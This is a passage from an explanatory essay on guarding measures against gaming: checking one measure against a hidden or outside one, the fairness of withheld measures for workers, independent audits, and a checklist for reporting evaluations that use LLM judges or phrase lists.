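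The comparison works only if the two measures have different weaknesses. Scores on a second word list with similar entries would probably rise along with scores on the first. The comparison also works only while nobody acts on the second measure in a way that reveals it. If managers' bonuses start to follow the hidden ratings, the managers will try to work out what the raters like.

Outcomes outside the text are harder to change by rewording, which is why the Arizona police trial looked at use of force and complaints. For company filings, an auditor could check whether a firm later had to correct its accounts. Such outcomes tend to be rare, slow to appear and affected by many other things. The restaurant chain would need about 10,800 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complaints from 2% to 1.5% of visits.

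People can also game outcomes. A manager can reduce the number of complaints by making the complaint form hard to find. An outside outcome may also measure something different from the construct. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because many people who see harmful content never report it. A disagreement between the text measure and the outcome is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

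Whether a withheld measure is fair to workers depends mostly on what the employer withholds and how it uses the results. Exam candidates know the syllabus but not the questions, and few people think that unfair. Similarly, an employer can tell cashiers what good service looks like and that people will rate randomly chosen visits, without revealing which ones. The easiest way for cashiers to meet the standard is then to serve customers well.

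A hidden standard is much harder to justify, since workers can't aim for it or contest it. An employer that wants a secret measure should use it only to check the published one, not to discipline individuals. Similarly, Pinterest takes no action against posts or users based on the labels from its measurement system. This also gives users less reason to game the labels.

Outsiders have a harder time checking a measure that is withheld. The employer or developer could let an independent auditor hold the measure and report its error rates. Another option is to retire each set of test items after a fixed period and publish it with the human labels, so that outsiders can check past results. Both options cost money, and the second requires a steady supply of new items. Human ratings of randomly chosen items need the least secrecy, since the auditor can publish the full rating guide and withhold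 only the choice of items.

### What to report when evaluating a model's outputs

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ends with a checklist for studies that use LLM judges. The version here adapts it to cover gaming and word lists too. An evaluation should report:

- **The measure:** the construct, and the exact phrase list, or the judge's version, prompt and cut-off.
- **The human labels:** how many there are, when and how the auditor drew them, which models they cover, and how often the raters agreed.
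- **The error rates:** recall and the false positive rate for each model separately, with intervals.
- **The correction:** whether the headline figure is raw or corrected, by which method, and whether the interval includes uncertainty about the error rates.
- **Unclear responses:** how many the measure could not classify, and how the result changes if they count the other way.
- **Rewording:** how often the tag changes when only the wording does, and how often the measure flags harmless text in the same style.
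- **Exposure:** whether the developer used the measure, or anything similar, to train the model or to choose which version to release.
- **The outputs:** the saved responses, or a way for other researchers to score them again.
- **The strength of the claim:** a weaker conclusion if recall is low or the error rates differ between models, even when one of the correction methods gives a clear answer.
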